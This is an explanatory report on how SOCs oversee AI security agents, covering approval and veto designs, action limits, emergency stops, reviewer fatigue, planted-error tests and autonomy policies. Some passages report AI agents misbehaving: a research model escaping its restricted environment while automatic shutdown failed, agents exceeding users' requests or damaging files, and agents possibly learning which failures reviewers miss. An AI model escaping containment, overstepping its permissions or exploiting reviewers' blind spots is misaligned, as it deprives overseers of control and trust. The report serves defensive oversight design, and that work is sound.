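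Automated systems can sometimes act without approval even when a product setting appears to require it. Microsoft's *Exclude assets from automated responses in automatic attack disruption* lists five levels of automation for a group of devices, including "Semi - require approval for all folders", which it describes as requiring approval for all remediation actions. Microsoft says elsewhere that attack disruption, its system for containing attacks automatically, can still act without approval at the "Semi" levels, although an administrator who chose this one could reasonably expect a person to approve every isolation. Only "No automated response" prevents attack disruption from acting without approval, and it also turns off automated investigation on those devices.

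With a veto window, the agent announces an action and a countdown starts. If an analyst objects before it ends, the gateway cancels the action; otherwise the action goes ahead. The agent can therefore respond to a real attack while the analyst is asleep, but it will also act on a false alarm. The window has to be long enough for someone to read the evidence, and an intruder can continue the attack during that time. There seems to be no published measurement of how often analysts use a veto in time.

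Silence therefore means refusal under approval and consent under a veto window. The threshold formulas can help choose between them. If nobody answers, the choice is between acting and dismissing. With p again as the probability of an attack, silence should count as consent if (1 − p)C, the average cost of wrongful containment, is less than pL, the average loss from ignoring an attack. This is the same as

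p > C / (C + L)

With the earlier figures, this is 0.5% for the laptop and 20% for the domain controller. An agent that is 45% sure of an attack on the domain controller should therefore ask first, because 45% is below the 71% needed to act without asking. If nobody answers, it should go ahead, because 45% is above 20%.

That last conclusion assumes that wrongly isolating the domain controller would cost only $500,000 because someone would quickly reverse it. A quick reversal is unlikely in a SOC where nobody answers at night. If the mistake lasted until morning and cost $3 million, the cutoff would rise to 60%, and silence should count as refusal.

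Reasonable defaults for some common actions might look like this:

| Action | If nobody answers | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| End an account's sessions | Go ahead | The user can sign in again |
| Isolate an office laptop | Go ahead, for a limited time | One person loses some work |
| Disable an account that runs payments | Don't act, and call a second person | Losses grow quickly, and engineers may look elsewhere for the cause |
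| Isolate a hospital's scan server | Block only the suspicious connections, and call a second person | Either mistake could injure patients |
| Wipe a machine | Don't act | Wiping destroys evidence, and isolating the machine is usually enough for now |
| Dismiss an alert | Leave it open | Nobody may look at it again |

### Containment that expires

An agent can also act before an analyst reviews the action, if the action is set to expire. The gateway disables the account at once, sets a timer for, say, an hour, and alerts an analyst. It re-enables the account when the timer runs out unless the analyst renews the containment.

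Expiry limits how long an unnoticed mistake can last and keeps an emergency measure from becoming permanent by accident. But if the attack is real and nobody renews the containment, the intruder regains access to the account. A one-hour limit may also be far too long for the scan server.

The timer has to run in the gateway so that the release still happens if the agent crashes. The gateway must also block the agent from disabling the same account again without a person's approval. An agent that reads the same evidence will probably reach the same verdict, so without this block the containment would never really expire.

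Microsoft's *Automatic attack disruption* describes a "contain user" action that temporarily limits what a suspicious account can do on the network. But when the system locks a user of SAP, a widely used business program, an administrator has to unlock the user by hand. Microsoft also warns that a company's own script for keeping current employees' accounts enabled could switch a disabled account back on during an attack.

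### Limits on number and protected systems

A limit on how many systems an agent may act on per hour stops it from repeating one mistake across the company. The gateway counts the affected systems and, once the count reaches the limit, holds further requests for a person to review. The count has to include all the agent's sessions. If each alert starts its own session and each session may disable five accounts, 40 sessions can disable 200. The gateway should also count every system an action affects, including any virtual servers on an isolated machine.

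A SOC can base the limit on its own history. If agents and analysts together disabled more than five accounts an hour in only six hours last year, a limit of five an hour would have interrupted the agent about six times, but those six hours may include the year's worst attacks. An intruder who knows about the limit could also use it up by setting off alerts on five unimportant accounts before using a sixth. An hourly limit also wouldn't stop an agent that mistakenly disables four accounts an hour, or 32 over an eight-hour night, but a daily limit would.

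Limiting the number of actions an agent can take does little to protect a single vital system, so SOCs also keep lists of systems the agent may never touch. Microsoft lets administrators exclude particular accounts, device groups and IP addresses from automatic containment, but recommends against it because exclusions weaken protection from serious attacks. The warning is sensible because intruders often target the same accounts that a company most wants to protect from the agent's mistakes. Still, letting the agent act on the login server could be worse. The SOC can reduce the danger of exclusions by immediately calling someone with the authority to act whenever an alert involves an excluded system.

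These lists can also have gaps. According to Microsoft's *Configure Defender for Identity automated response exclusions*, the exclusions don't apply to responses that a customer's own detection rules trigger. If a company excluded its payment account from attack disruption, one of its own rules could still disable the account. A gateway that checked every request against one list would avoid this.

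### Forty accounts at 3 a.m.

At 03:00, an agent flags 40 employee accounts as compromised because all of them seem to be signing in from Brazil. The analyst on call is asleep, and reaches a correct decision at 03:40 after waking up, signing in and reading the evidence. The company could have set up its gateway in one of three ways:

- **Approval:** the agent disables nothing until the analyst agrees.
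- **Veto window:** the agent disables all 40 accounts at 03:10 unless the analyst objects.
- **Expiring containment:** the agent disables five accounts at once, for an hour, and needs approval for the other 35.

In the first case, the attack is real, and someone who bought 40 passwords is copying files. Under approval, the attacker can use all 40 accounts for 40 minutes. The veto window cuts this to 10 minutes, and the analyst only has to leave the accounts disabled. Under expiring containment, the attacker loses five accounts immediately but keeps the other 35 until 03:40. The analyst then approves disabling those 35 and renews the containment of the first five.

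Disabling only five of the 40 accounts might still prevent most of the damage if those five include the most dangerous ones. For example, if two of the 40 belong to administrators, an attacker could use them to create new accounts or turn off logging. An agent that works through the list alphabetically might use up its limit on five interns' accounts before it reaches those two. The gateway should therefore require the agent to start with the accounts that have the most access.

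The alarm could instead be false, because a mobile phone company has begun routing its traffic through Brazil and 40 employees' phones are checking for email as they do every night. In that case, nobody loses access under approval. With the veto window, all 40 are locked out from 03:10 to at least 03:40. Most are asleep, but a warehouse supervisor on the night shift may be unable to release the morning's deliveries. Expiring containment locks out five people for 40 minutes.

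The table gives totals in account-hours, so two accounts for half an hour count as one account-hour. It also shows what happens if the analyst sleeps through the call and nobody looks until 08:00.

| Arrangement | Attacker's access, decision at 03:40 | Attacker's access, decision at 08:00 | Employees' lost access, decision at 03:40 | Employees' lost access, decision at 08:00 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
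| Approval | 27 | 200 | 0 | 0 |
| Veto window | 7 | 7 | 20 | 193 |
| Expiring containment, limit of five | 23 | 195 | 3 | 5 |

Approval and the veto window differ only between 03:10 and the analyst's decision, when approval leaves the accounts open and the veto window keeps them locked. If an hour of an attacker's access does ten times as much harm as an hour of an employee's lost access, the veto window does less harm on average whenever the chance of a real attack is above 1 in 11, or about 9%. But the same routing change caused every alert, so the agent is either right about all 40 accounts or wrong about all of them. A company that can't accept locking out 40 people by mistake may prefer the limit of five even when it does more harm on average.

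Containment that expires works badly if the attack is real and nobody answers, because the attacker regains the five accounts at 04:00. The simplest fix is to phone a second person at 03:10 instead of relying on one. If that person decided at 03:25, the attacker would have about 15 account-hours instead of 195.

The company could also treat mild and severe actions differently. At 03:00, the gateway could end the sessions on all 40 accounts and require a fresh sign-in with a second proof of identity. This would barely affect a sleeping employee but would stop an attacker who has only the password. The gateway could also disable the five most powerful accounts for an hour and wait for a person before disabling the rest.

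### Staged release and tested rollback

A SOC can release the agent in stages. A new version first assesses old alerts, then makes recommendations that analysts compare with their own decisions, and then acts on a small share of machines before it acts on all of them. The team decides in advance how many mistakes at each stage will stop the release. This keeps a bad update from reaching every machine at once, as the faulty McAfee signatures did. Digital Watch's *Agentic AI risks outlined in joint cyber agency guidance* reports that the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint guidance from several national cyber agencies, recommends deploying agents progressively.

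Small stages miss rare faults. If a new version wrongly disables one account in 200, its first 50 actions have a 78% chance of including no mistake. The SOC would need to check about 600 actions to have a 95% chance of seeing one. The first stage should also include different kinds of machines, because an agent that handles office laptops well may still misjudge a server.

The SOC needs to test how it will reverse an agent's mistakes before one gets through. Microsoft says that a customer's security team can undo all of attack disruption's automatic actions. An analyst does this from the details of the action, according to Microsoft's *Details and results of an automatic attack disruption action*. If the analyst starts at 03:40 and has to repeat this for 40 employees' accounts, at a minute each, the last employee won't get back in until 04:20.

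A SOC could test whether its staff can reverse an agent's actions by disabling 40 dummy accounts, having the night analyst restore them, and checking that each one can sign in. It could then repeat the test with the usual login server unavailable, because in a real incident the agent may have isolated that server. Cloudflare might have learned from such a rehearsal that its administration tool would fail in a storage outage.

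### How quickly can someone stop an agent?

The best public figure for an emergency stop comes from AI research. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a system that tracks jobs running on the company's research models. It can halt a job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it. A report in Chinese, 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026) ("OpenAI deploys its 'Control Room' system"), explains how it works. A monitoring system sends the job's identification number to Control Room, which marks the job as stopped. When the job next requests output from the model, the software that runs the model checks the job's permission and blocks the request. The stop can take up to 35 seconds because that software keeps a temporary copy of the permissions. OpenAI is trying to make the stop immediate.

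This limit works outside the model, so a stopped job can't continue by ignoring an instruction. But the 35 seconds don't include the time before someone, or the monitoring system, decides to stop the job. In September 2026, for example, an OpenAI research model found a way out of its restricted environment. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it manually. If the person had immediately used a working 35-second stop, the run would have ended within about 19 minutes, and almost all of that time would have been spent noticing the problem.

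An agent that disables one account a second could disable 35 accounts during those 35 seconds. With a limit of five accounts, it would disable no more than five, however long the stop took. Limiting the number of actions is therefore more dependable than relying on a fast stop, especially at night.

Control Room also refuses all requests if it breaks down or if someone tampers with it. This is a sensible default for research, where an unnecessary stop mostly wastes time. It is riskier in a SOC, because an intruder who can break the stop system could turn off the company's defending agents. A SOC that copies this design needs fixed rules that keep blocking obvious attacks, and people who can take over the rest of the agents' work.

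Stopping an agent does not undo what it has done. If someone presses the button at 03:11 in the veto-window case, all 40 accounts stay disabled. Commands the agent has already sent may also take effect later, for instance when a switched-off laptop comes back online and receives an isolation command. After halting the model, the SOC has to withdraw the agent's permissions, cancel any waiting commands and list everything the agent changed. People then have to review the list, because reversing every action automatically would also release the machines the agent was right to isolate.

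### Can people approve the actions of thousands of agents?

Some security executives think that human approval is already impractical. Francis deSousa, the chief operating officer of Google Cloud, says in *Humans Can't Keep Up With AI Agents And Shouldn't Try* (Witts, 2026) that a human in the loop is "just too slow" for many defensive tasks during an attack by AI agents, and that a breach can take as little as 30 seconds. *AI agent security must move beyond human-in-the-loop, experts say* (TechTarget, 2026) adds that companies expect to deploy thousands of agents, which also makes approval difficult.

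If every action needs approval and 2,000 agents each make three requests a day, analysts who spend two minutes on each request would need 200 hours a day, the full working time of 25 people. They would also be likely to stop reading the requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says that users of its coding agent, who by default approve each command and file change, eventually stop paying close attention to what they approve.

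Defenders of approval reply that people don't have to approve everything. *Why human-in-the-loop authorization is essential for securing AI agents* (Sarginson, 2026) calls for human authorization that a company can verify. In their joint guidance, the cyber agencies ask for human approval of high-impact actions. Oltsik, an industry analyst, told SiliconANGLE that companies need to be "much more sensitive to where the human in the loop takes place", but that people will still have to make decisions. If only 1% of the 6,000 daily requests are high-impact, spending ten minutes on each would take ten hours of analyst time.

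This reply is stronger on the numbers than on speed. If an attack really takes 30 seconds, even a short veto window is too long, and only immediate action can help. That is a good reason to let agents immediately contain laptops and ordinary accounts for a limited time, but a much weaker reason to let them isolate a domain controller, because a mistake there could stop the whole company from working.

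People seem to stop approving each step as they use agents more. *The human in the loop illusion*, by Resilient Cyber, cites Anthropic's data on its coding agent, in which new users let the agent act without any approvals in about 20% of sessions and users with 750 sessions do so in more than 40%. But the experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. Resilient Cyber considers this a deliberate change in how they supervise the agent, which is plausible, although the figures don't measure how many mistakes either group missed. Programmers can also often restore an earlier version of their code, and they are usually at their desks to interrupt the agent, whereas a security analyst may be asleep when an agent responds to an attack at night.

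Requiring approval only for high-impact actions can also miss many small actions that add up to a large one. OpenAI similarly says that when a model works for hours or days, checking individual actions no longer shows where the whole run is heading. A SOC can partly solve this by asking an analyst to approve a plan with fixed limits, such as disabling up to 40 accounts that match a certain sign-in pattern until 04:30. The analyst makes one decision instead of 40, and the gateway keeps the agent within the limits. But the analyst needs to see which accounts are on the list, because one of them may run payments.

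## How can analysts stay attentive and skilled enough to oversee an agent?

When a person has to approve, renew or audit an agent's actions, the control works only if that person is paying attention and knows what an attack looks like. An agent can weaken both attention and skill, because it takes over the work that kept analysts alert and taught them their job. A SOC can counter this by leaving some of that work to analysts, but nobody seems to have tested most of the proposed remedies in a SOC.

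### Bainbridge's argument

The classic statement of the problem comes from Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, which is mainly about the people who run industrial plants. The argument has four steps:

1. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate. The operator is left to watch the automation and take over when it fails.
2. Skill depends on practice. People recall knowledge more easily when they use it often, and they develop it only by using it and finding out whether it worked.
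3. An operator who mostly watches therefore loses skill.
4. The operator has to take over when something unusual has gone wrong, which takes more skill than normal work.

Automation leaves the hardest cases to someone who is out of practice and may also know too little about the current situation. Bainbridge notes that operators who controlled a plant manually would come in 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to get a feel for what it was doing, and someone who suddenly has to take over doesn't have that time. Watching is difficult too, because even highly motivated people can't pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display where almost nothing happens. Making them keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

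The loss of diagnostic skill that Bainbridge describes is more relevant to a SOC than the loss of physical skills, such as the timing needed to adjust a valve smoothly, which have no real equivalent in security. But Bainbridge also says that operators who handle frequent alarms get plenty of practice, and many analysts still handle them. If an agent cuts a day's alerts from 1,010 to 59, analysts still have 59 to investigate, but they lose the steady exposure to ordinary activity that teaches them what is normal on their network. They also get less practice as the agent improves, which is why Bainbridge concludes that the most successful automation may need the most spending on training.

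### Where will senior analysts come from?

Bainbridge reported a concern that early automated plants were relying on skills their operators had learned through manual control, and that the next generation of operators would not have those skills. WWT, a technology company with its own design for autonomous security operations, makes the same argument about SOCs in *The Watch Problem*, saying that triage "is where security analysts are made". An analyst who has seen 50,000 alerts develops a feel for what looks wrong, and a SOC that automates triage may have nobody with that experience in six years.

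Analysts may learn less from triage than this suggests. If 0.9% of alerts are real, 50,000 alerts include about 450 attacks, but at the rate NCSA recorded, they would include only about four. Analysts also rarely find out whether an alert they dismissed was real, so they miss the feedback that Bainbridge considers essential. A junior analyst might learn more from 500 well-chosen cases with a senior colleague's comments than from closing the same Java alert 5,000 times, but someone has to choose those cases and make time for the comments.

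Employers may be doing the opposite. In a survey by the security company Abnormal, reported by DIGIT, half of security leaders said AI would reduce the need for new SOC staff to shadow colleagues and get hands-on experience. In a SANS Institute survey of more than 900 security leaders and human resources staff, reported by SC Media (2026), only 39% said AI had not led to reductions in roles, including hiring freezes. The reductions affected entry-level analysts most often (32%). A commentary published by the professional association ISC2 (2026) predicts that entry-level staff will supervise models and check their output instead of filtering alerts. That would keep the jobs, but beginners would have to find mistakes in work they have never done themselves. The commentary therefore calls for apprenticeships and mentoring by senior staff.

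No published study seems to have measured whether analysts lose skill after a SOC adopts an agent. Gartner predicts that basic analysis skills will erode in 75% of SOC teams by 2030, according to The Nation Thailand's *Can security operations ever be fully autonomous?*. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) warns that security staff may lose the expertise to intervene when an AI is wrong, based on studies from medicine and other fields. WWT's main example of this risk is Air France flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after its autopilot disengaged and the pilots could not recover control. WWT blames a lack of practice at flying by hand, which contributed to the crash, but ice had also blocked the aircraft's speed sensors.

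The case for skill loss in SOCs is therefore based on other professions and a plausible mechanism. That is enough to justify modest precautions and regular testing of analysts on the same kind of unaided investigation, once before the agent arrives and every six months afterwards. It would also help to distinguish analysts who learned to investigate before the agent arrived from those who started later. *AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, defines deskilling as the loss of a skill someone once had, and its remedy is to bring back the practice that AI displaced. Analysts who started after the agent arrived need to be taught the skill for the first time.

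### Does overseeing an agent wear people down?

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) extend Bainbridge's argument to AI agents, summarizing the problem as "oversight degrades the overseer". They argue that agents need oversight while they operate because nobody can test in advance everything an agent might do. The overseer then has to follow plans, tool calls and explanations that arrive faster than anyone can read, usually while working on a task of their own. People cope by taking shortcuts, such as assuming that an agent will follow its plan. Over time they investigate less for themselves, lose practice and become less able to tell when the agent is wrong.

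They also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers often train systems on people's approvals. If tired reviewers approve whatever sounds confident, training rewards confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, which weaken the next review further. An agent might also learn which failures reviewers are unlikely to notice. Blackpoint's account-suspending agent retrains on analysts' decisions, so the same could happen with it, although there is no evidence that it has.

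Their proposals fall into six groups:

- **Friction:** reviewers record their own view first, decide whether to see the AI's answer at all, or say what evidence would change their mind.
- **Fewer, better decisions:** the organization limits what the agent may do alone, automates routine checks and presents related actions together.
- **Monitoring:** managers track how long reviews take and how often reviewers disagree or ask for evidence. They also plant known errors and audit past decisions.
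- **Training:** reviewers regularly do the underlying work without AI, and learn to notice when their attention is slipping.
- **Scheduling:** reviewers take breaks, rotate between tasks and share long jobs.
- **Job design:** reviewers have the right expertise, do not benefit from an approval and have no targets that reward speed.

Mitchell and colleagues recommend combining these measures and point out that breaks, rotation, planted errors and audits can work even after a reviewer's judgment has slipped. They concede that monitoring reviewers is workplace surveillance and that people may game the measures. They do not test the proposals.

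The paper addresses three objections. The first is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. The paper argues that a search engine gives people documents to judge, whereas an agent asks them to authorize actions in a plan that is already running, and that agents are changing too fast for people to catch up. The evidence on adaptation is mixed. Experienced users of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, interrupt it more often than beginners do, which looks like adaptation, but many developers say they have become less careful.

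The second objection is that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree, but say that people need their own judgment to use an explanation, and that no interface can fix exhaustion or poor staffing. The third objection is that well-aligned AI will make oversight unnecessary. They answer that this depends on advances nobody has demonstrated, and that training on human preferences can't replace oversight if the people giving the ratings are no longer paying attention. In a SOC, even a well-aligned agent can make mistakes because it lacks context. For example, it might isolate the wrong laptop because nobody told it that payroll runs there that night.

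The argument's weakest point is that it treats using AI and overseeing it as the same thing. One study the paper cites found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, but those people had handed over the work. An analyst who properly investigates the agent's verdicts is still practicing their skills, so shallow review may cause the damage, rather than oversight itself. It is therefore important to know how people review agents' requests when they have many of them.

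### How often do people approve agents' requests?

The best figures come from programmers, whose coding agents ask permission to run commands or change files. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao et al., 2026) cites a report that Claude Code users approve 93% of these requests. A perfect reviewer would also approve 93% if that many requests were harmless, so distinguishing careful reviewers from careless ones would require the approval rate for harmful requests.

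Salerno and colleagues also surveyed practitioners, 107 of whom answered questions about permissions. About 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skim them, and 21% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, but 77% said they check requests more closely when the agent wants to write, delete or gain extra privileges. These answers are self-reported, and the researchers suspect that care has declined more than respondents said.

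People who check one kind of agent work carefully may still be careless about another. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without close review. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents did this more often than those who didn't. An analyst may likewise read an agent's report closely but pay little attention to the containment request at the bottom.

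Asking analysts for approval less often may not improve oversight by itself. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. One group decided on each action individually. Another first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, which cut the average number of requests from 18 to about 11. The group that set rules blocked a smaller share of the excessive actions, by 20 percentage points. Its members chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead. The two designs differed in several ways, so Yan can't say which difference mattered. But the result is a reason for caution if a SOC plans to rely on "ask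 an analyst" as its rule for every difficult case.

Requests can also be too vague to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files. In 31 of them, the request showed a command without making its effect clear, and in 80, users had turned on automatic approval. The sample includes only cases that went wrong, so it can't show how often approval works. An analyst would also struggle to judge a request like "run script cleanup.py on FIN-07" because it doesn't show what the script does.

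None of these rates applies directly to a SOC, because programmers approve many trivial commands, while containment requests are rarer and more serious. A SOC can measure its own approval rate from the gateway's records, but it should report approvals of justified and mistaken requests separately.

### Showing the evidence

Banstola and colleagues explain why the Companion's screenshots persuaded the university analysts. The text-only model could invent a search result, but separate software captured each screenshot from the original page. The screenshots make claims easier to check, but the study did not measure whether analysts caught more mistakes.

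Other research suggests that analysts might not notice an agent's mistakes. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 participants, of how people check an agent that browses the web. In the first, the agent had to calculate the savings from an aquarium membership. Ten of 12 completed attempts were wrong, often because the agent could not find a child's ticket price and guessed it. Only half of the participants whose agent guessed the price noticed that it had.

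The second study compared three summaries of the agent's work. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants recognized this 39% of the time with a flowchart of its steps, 52% with text linked to sources, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People who missed errors often said the steps looked reasonable or they could see supporting evidence. The third study tested an improved version of the list. Participants found errors faster, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve, and they were more confident when they missed an error. The study had only twelve participants, too few to rule out a real benefit, but SOC analysts who like a new screen may not be catching more mistakes with it.

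Rajhans (2025), in *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces*, tested different styles of explanation on simulated security alerts. The 24 participants, half analysts and half graduate students, each judged four alerts with each style.

| Explanation | Correct decisions | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence score only | 65% | 18 seconds |
| Reasons in two or three sentences | 71% | 17 seconds |
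| What would change the verdict | 78% | 21 seconds |
| Confidence score, with reasons on request | 82% | 19 seconds |

The difference between the last two could be due to chance. Participants worked about as fast as the 20-second approval in the clerk's case, so explanations may help even under that time pressure. But Rajhans did not test alerts without any explanation or report how often participants caught wrong recommendations. Novices also sometimes accepted fluent written reasons uncritically.

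Together, these results support showing analysts what the agent failed to find and what it assumed, alongside the evidence for its verdict. For the clerk's laptop, the screen might read, "No travel record found. Payroll schedule not checked." An analyst could act on either fact within 20 seconds but couldn't learn either from a screenshot of the Brazilian login.

### Judging before seeing the agent's answer

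Analysts can't simply adopt the agent's verdict if they have to record their own before seeing it. Microsoft's phishing trial gives this practice some indirect support, since analysts who worked without the agent's verdicts missed far fewer of the planted attacks than those who had them. The practice isn't completely effective, though, because the pathology experts mentioned earlier recorded their own estimates first and still abandoned some correct ones.

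The West Point study also had participants answer before seeing any advice. Its 236 cadets and 702 young, university-educated members of the public had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then got advice that supposedly came from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. When the AI's advice was wrong, cadets had an estimated 8.3% chance of following it, and the public 18.2%, after adjusting for age, sex, skill at the task and attitudes to AI. The unadjusted rates given earlier are lower because they also count trials in which the advice was right.

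*What is Human in Judgment?* suggests that military education may explain the gap. But the researchers surveyed the public in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, and did not assign anyone to training. In their model, AI knowledge and experience did not predict who followed wrong advice, so a SOC can't conclude that an AI course would help. The study also doesn't show that answering first works, because every participant did so.

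The task was also easier to check than most alerts. In the rounds that produced these figures, the picture showed every feature needed to identify the aircraft, whereas an analyst may need to search several logs. As in Microsoft's trial, wrong advice was common and the session was short, at about 12 minutes. The study also did not test whether people notice a threat when the AI raises no alarm, as happens when an agent wrongly dismisses an alert.

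If analysts judged every case before seeing the agent's conclusion, they would use up much of the time the agent saves. If each judgment takes 10 minutes, 59 alerts a day would take almost 10 hours. Judging six of them this way would take an hour and still show how often analysts and the agent disagree when neither has influenced the other.

### Planting known errors

The simulated requests suggested earlier for measuring analysts can also be hidden among real requests as a routine test. The gateway must recognize them and refuse to carry them out even if an analyst approves. Analysts should learn the correct decision immediately after each test.

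An analyst who catches 15 of 20 planted errors could plausibly have a true detection rate anywhere from about 50% to 90%. Such results can reveal a serious problem across a team, but they are not precise enough to rank individual analysts. Ranking would also encourage analysts to look for tests instead of attacks.

Planting errors also leads reviewers to expect more of them. If one real request in 200 is wrong and planted errors make up 2% of all requests, reviewers see a wrong request about once in 40, five times as often as before. They will probably pay more attention, but their score will overstate how well they would do without the tests. Bainbridge warned against artificially raising a computer's failure rate because operators would stop trusting it. Telling analysts that tests occur, and labeling each one after the decision, should reduce the risk of losing trust because analysts can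 see which errors were the agent's. There seems to be no published trial of planted errors in a working SOC.

### Auditing the alerts an agent closed

Planted errors test the reviewer, while an audit of dismissed alerts tests the agent. Small random audits find very little when mistakes are rare. If one dismissal in 1,000 is wrong, the chance that a random sample of 300 includes at least one mistake is

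1 − 0.999<sup>300</sup> ≈ 26%

The SOC needs to check about 3,000 to have a 95% chance. A clean audit of 300 is also weak reassurance, because the error rate could still be as high as 1 in 100.

These figures assume that auditors recognize every mistake. If they see the agent's verdict and catch only 54% of its missed attacks, as in Microsoft's trial, the chance of finding a missed attack in 300 checks falls to 15%. The SOC then needs about 5,500 checks instead of 3,000.

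Reviewing the dismissals most likely to be wrong is more efficient. Suppose an agent closes 10,000 alerts a month, 10 of them wrongly. The SOC marks 1,000 of these dismissals as risky because the agent's searches came back empty, the type of alert was new or the machine was important, and these 1,000 include eight of the 10 mistakes.

| Audit of 300 dismissals | Mistakes found on average | Chance of finding at least one |
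|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.3 | 26% |
| All from the risky group | 2.4 | 94% |
| 250 risky, 50 from the rest | 2.0 | 90% |

The value of checking an agent's decision depends on the consequences of an error as well as the error rate. With the earlier figures, ignoring an attack on the domain controller does 20 times as much damage as ignoring one on a laptop. If the agent is equally reliable on both, checking a dismissed alert about the controller is worth 20 times as much as checking one about the laptop.

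The SOC should keep some random checks because it may be wrong about which alerts are risky, and an attacker who learns its criteria could avoid meeting them. It also has to calculate separate error rates for the risky dismissals and the randomly checked ones. If it found two mistakes among 250 risky dismissals and applied that 0.8% error rate to all 10,000 dismissals, it would estimate 80 mistakes a month instead of 10.

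### Rotation and practice without the agent

Teams that rotate analysts to stay within Bainbridge's half-hour limit on attention lose time at each handover, because the new analyst has to learn what is happening. If catching up takes 15 minutes, rotating every half hour wastes half the shift, while rotating every two hours wastes an eighth. Analysts who approve a steady stream of varied requests can probably stay attentive longer than someone watching a quiet display. Nobody seems to have measured the best interval for a SOC, so a team could start with two hours and check whether analysts catch fewer planted errors toward the end of each turn.

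Bainbridge suggested that operators preserve their skills by controlling the plant by hand for a short part of each shift, or by practicing on a simulator if that was impractical. Analysts can practice by hand more easily than pilots or plant operators, because investigating an old alert endangers nobody. They could investigate alerts that the agent has already dismissed, without seeing its verdict. If ten analysts each investigated five of these alerts a shift, for 20 shifts a month, they would check 3,000 in three months. At 10 minutes per alert, this would take each analyst 50 minutes a shift. The same work would give the SOC a large audit of the agent's dismissals, with independent judgments, and give junior analysts triage experience they might otherwise miss.

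Junior analysts will overlook some attacks, so the SOC should mix in old alerts with known answers and have a senior analyst review the results with them. WWT recommends a similar practice from surgery, where doctors meet to work out what led to a patient's death and learn from it without assigning blame. The approach seems sensible, but no trial has shown that it preserves analysts' skills.

Practicing on old alerts prepares analysts poorly for attacks nobody has seen. Bainbridge recommends simulating events that the trainer knows about but the trainee doesn't, to teach general ways of investigating instead of fixed responses. The SOC should also practice working without the agent. Reading 1,010 alerts at two minutes each takes about 34 hours. If the company has cut its staff to three analysts a day, they have only 24 hours between them, so they need to practice choosing which alerts to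 leave unread.

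## Who sets the agent's authority, and who answers for its mistakes?

An agent's limits, drills and audits depend on someone deciding what it may do and keeping that decision up to date. Many organizations have no written policy on this. *The Security Autonomy Matrix* (Zeltser, 2026) cites a SANS survey in which 41% of organizations used generative AI for security work under a strict policy, while 39% used it informally with no policy. Whoever decides what the agent may do should also answer for the results, but after an accident it is easier to blame the analyst who clicked "approve".

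### One decision for each kind of action

Zeltser, a security practitioner, proposes a table with one row for each job in which an AI agent could make a costly or hard-to-reverse mistake. This Security Autonomy Matrix separates authority (what the agent may do) from autonomy (how independently it may do it). Zeltser adapts its five levels of autonomy from a scale for self-driving cars and explains them in a summary for SANS. Here they are applied to the clerk's account:

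| Level | How the account gets disabled |
|---|---|
| Manual | An analyst investigates and disables it without AI |
| Advisory | The agent recommends disabling it, and an analyst does so |
| Supervised | The agent disables it after an analyst approves |
| Conditional | The agent disables it alone, within set limits, and people handle exceptions |
| Independent | The agent disables it alone, and a person audits the action afterward |

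Zeltser considers the step from Supervised to Conditional the biggest, because the agent no longer needs approval for each action. The security leader sets a level for each kind of action: reading, writing, sending, spending and deleting. An agent that removes phishing emails might read mailboxes on its own but need approval for every deletion.

A row for disabling accounts might look like this, using the limits from the example of 40 accounts at 3 a.m.

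| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Workflow | Contain accounts that an intruder may be using |
| Autonomy | Reading login records: Independent. Disabling employees' accounts: Conditional, up to five an hour for one hour each, starting with those that have the most access. Disabling accounts that run payments: Supervised. Deleting accounts: Manual |
| Accountable person | The head of the SOC, by name |
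| Gate | The analyst on call renews or reverses each lockout, and a second person gets a call after 10 minutes |
| Residual risk | A false alarm locks out five people for an hour, or an attacker keeps using a sixth account. Expiry limits the first harm and the second call limits the other |
| Reevaluation trigger | Too many wrongful lockouts, any wrongful lockout of a payment account, or a new model. The row expires after six months |

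The row treats employee and payment accounts differently because Zeltser's five kinds of action are too broad on their own. Disabling an intern's account and disabling the account that runs payments both count as write actions.

Zeltser would let an agent act alone only when someone can reverse a mistake before the damage spreads. When applying this test, a SOC should count the time it takes to notice the mistake, because that delay caused most of the loss in the payment account example. For the same reason, the table also needs a row for dismissing alerts.

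The matrix is a proposal, and there seem to be no published results from SOCs that have used it. It also can't restrain an agent by itself. Zeltser notes that the team has to enforce each row through permission settings, or through a manual check where the software has no suitable setting.

### How an agent earns authority and loses it

*Trust, Then Autonomy* (bfilar, 2026) argues that the customer grants an agent autonomy over time, based on evidence, rather than the vendor building it into the product. The best evidence would come from a trial period in which the agent only recommends actions. Analysts would judge each case before seeing the recommendation, and a senior analyst would settle disagreements. The SOC could then calculate a separate error rate for each type of action, which matters because an agent that is good at spotting stolen passwords may still be bad at judging which servers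 can go offline.

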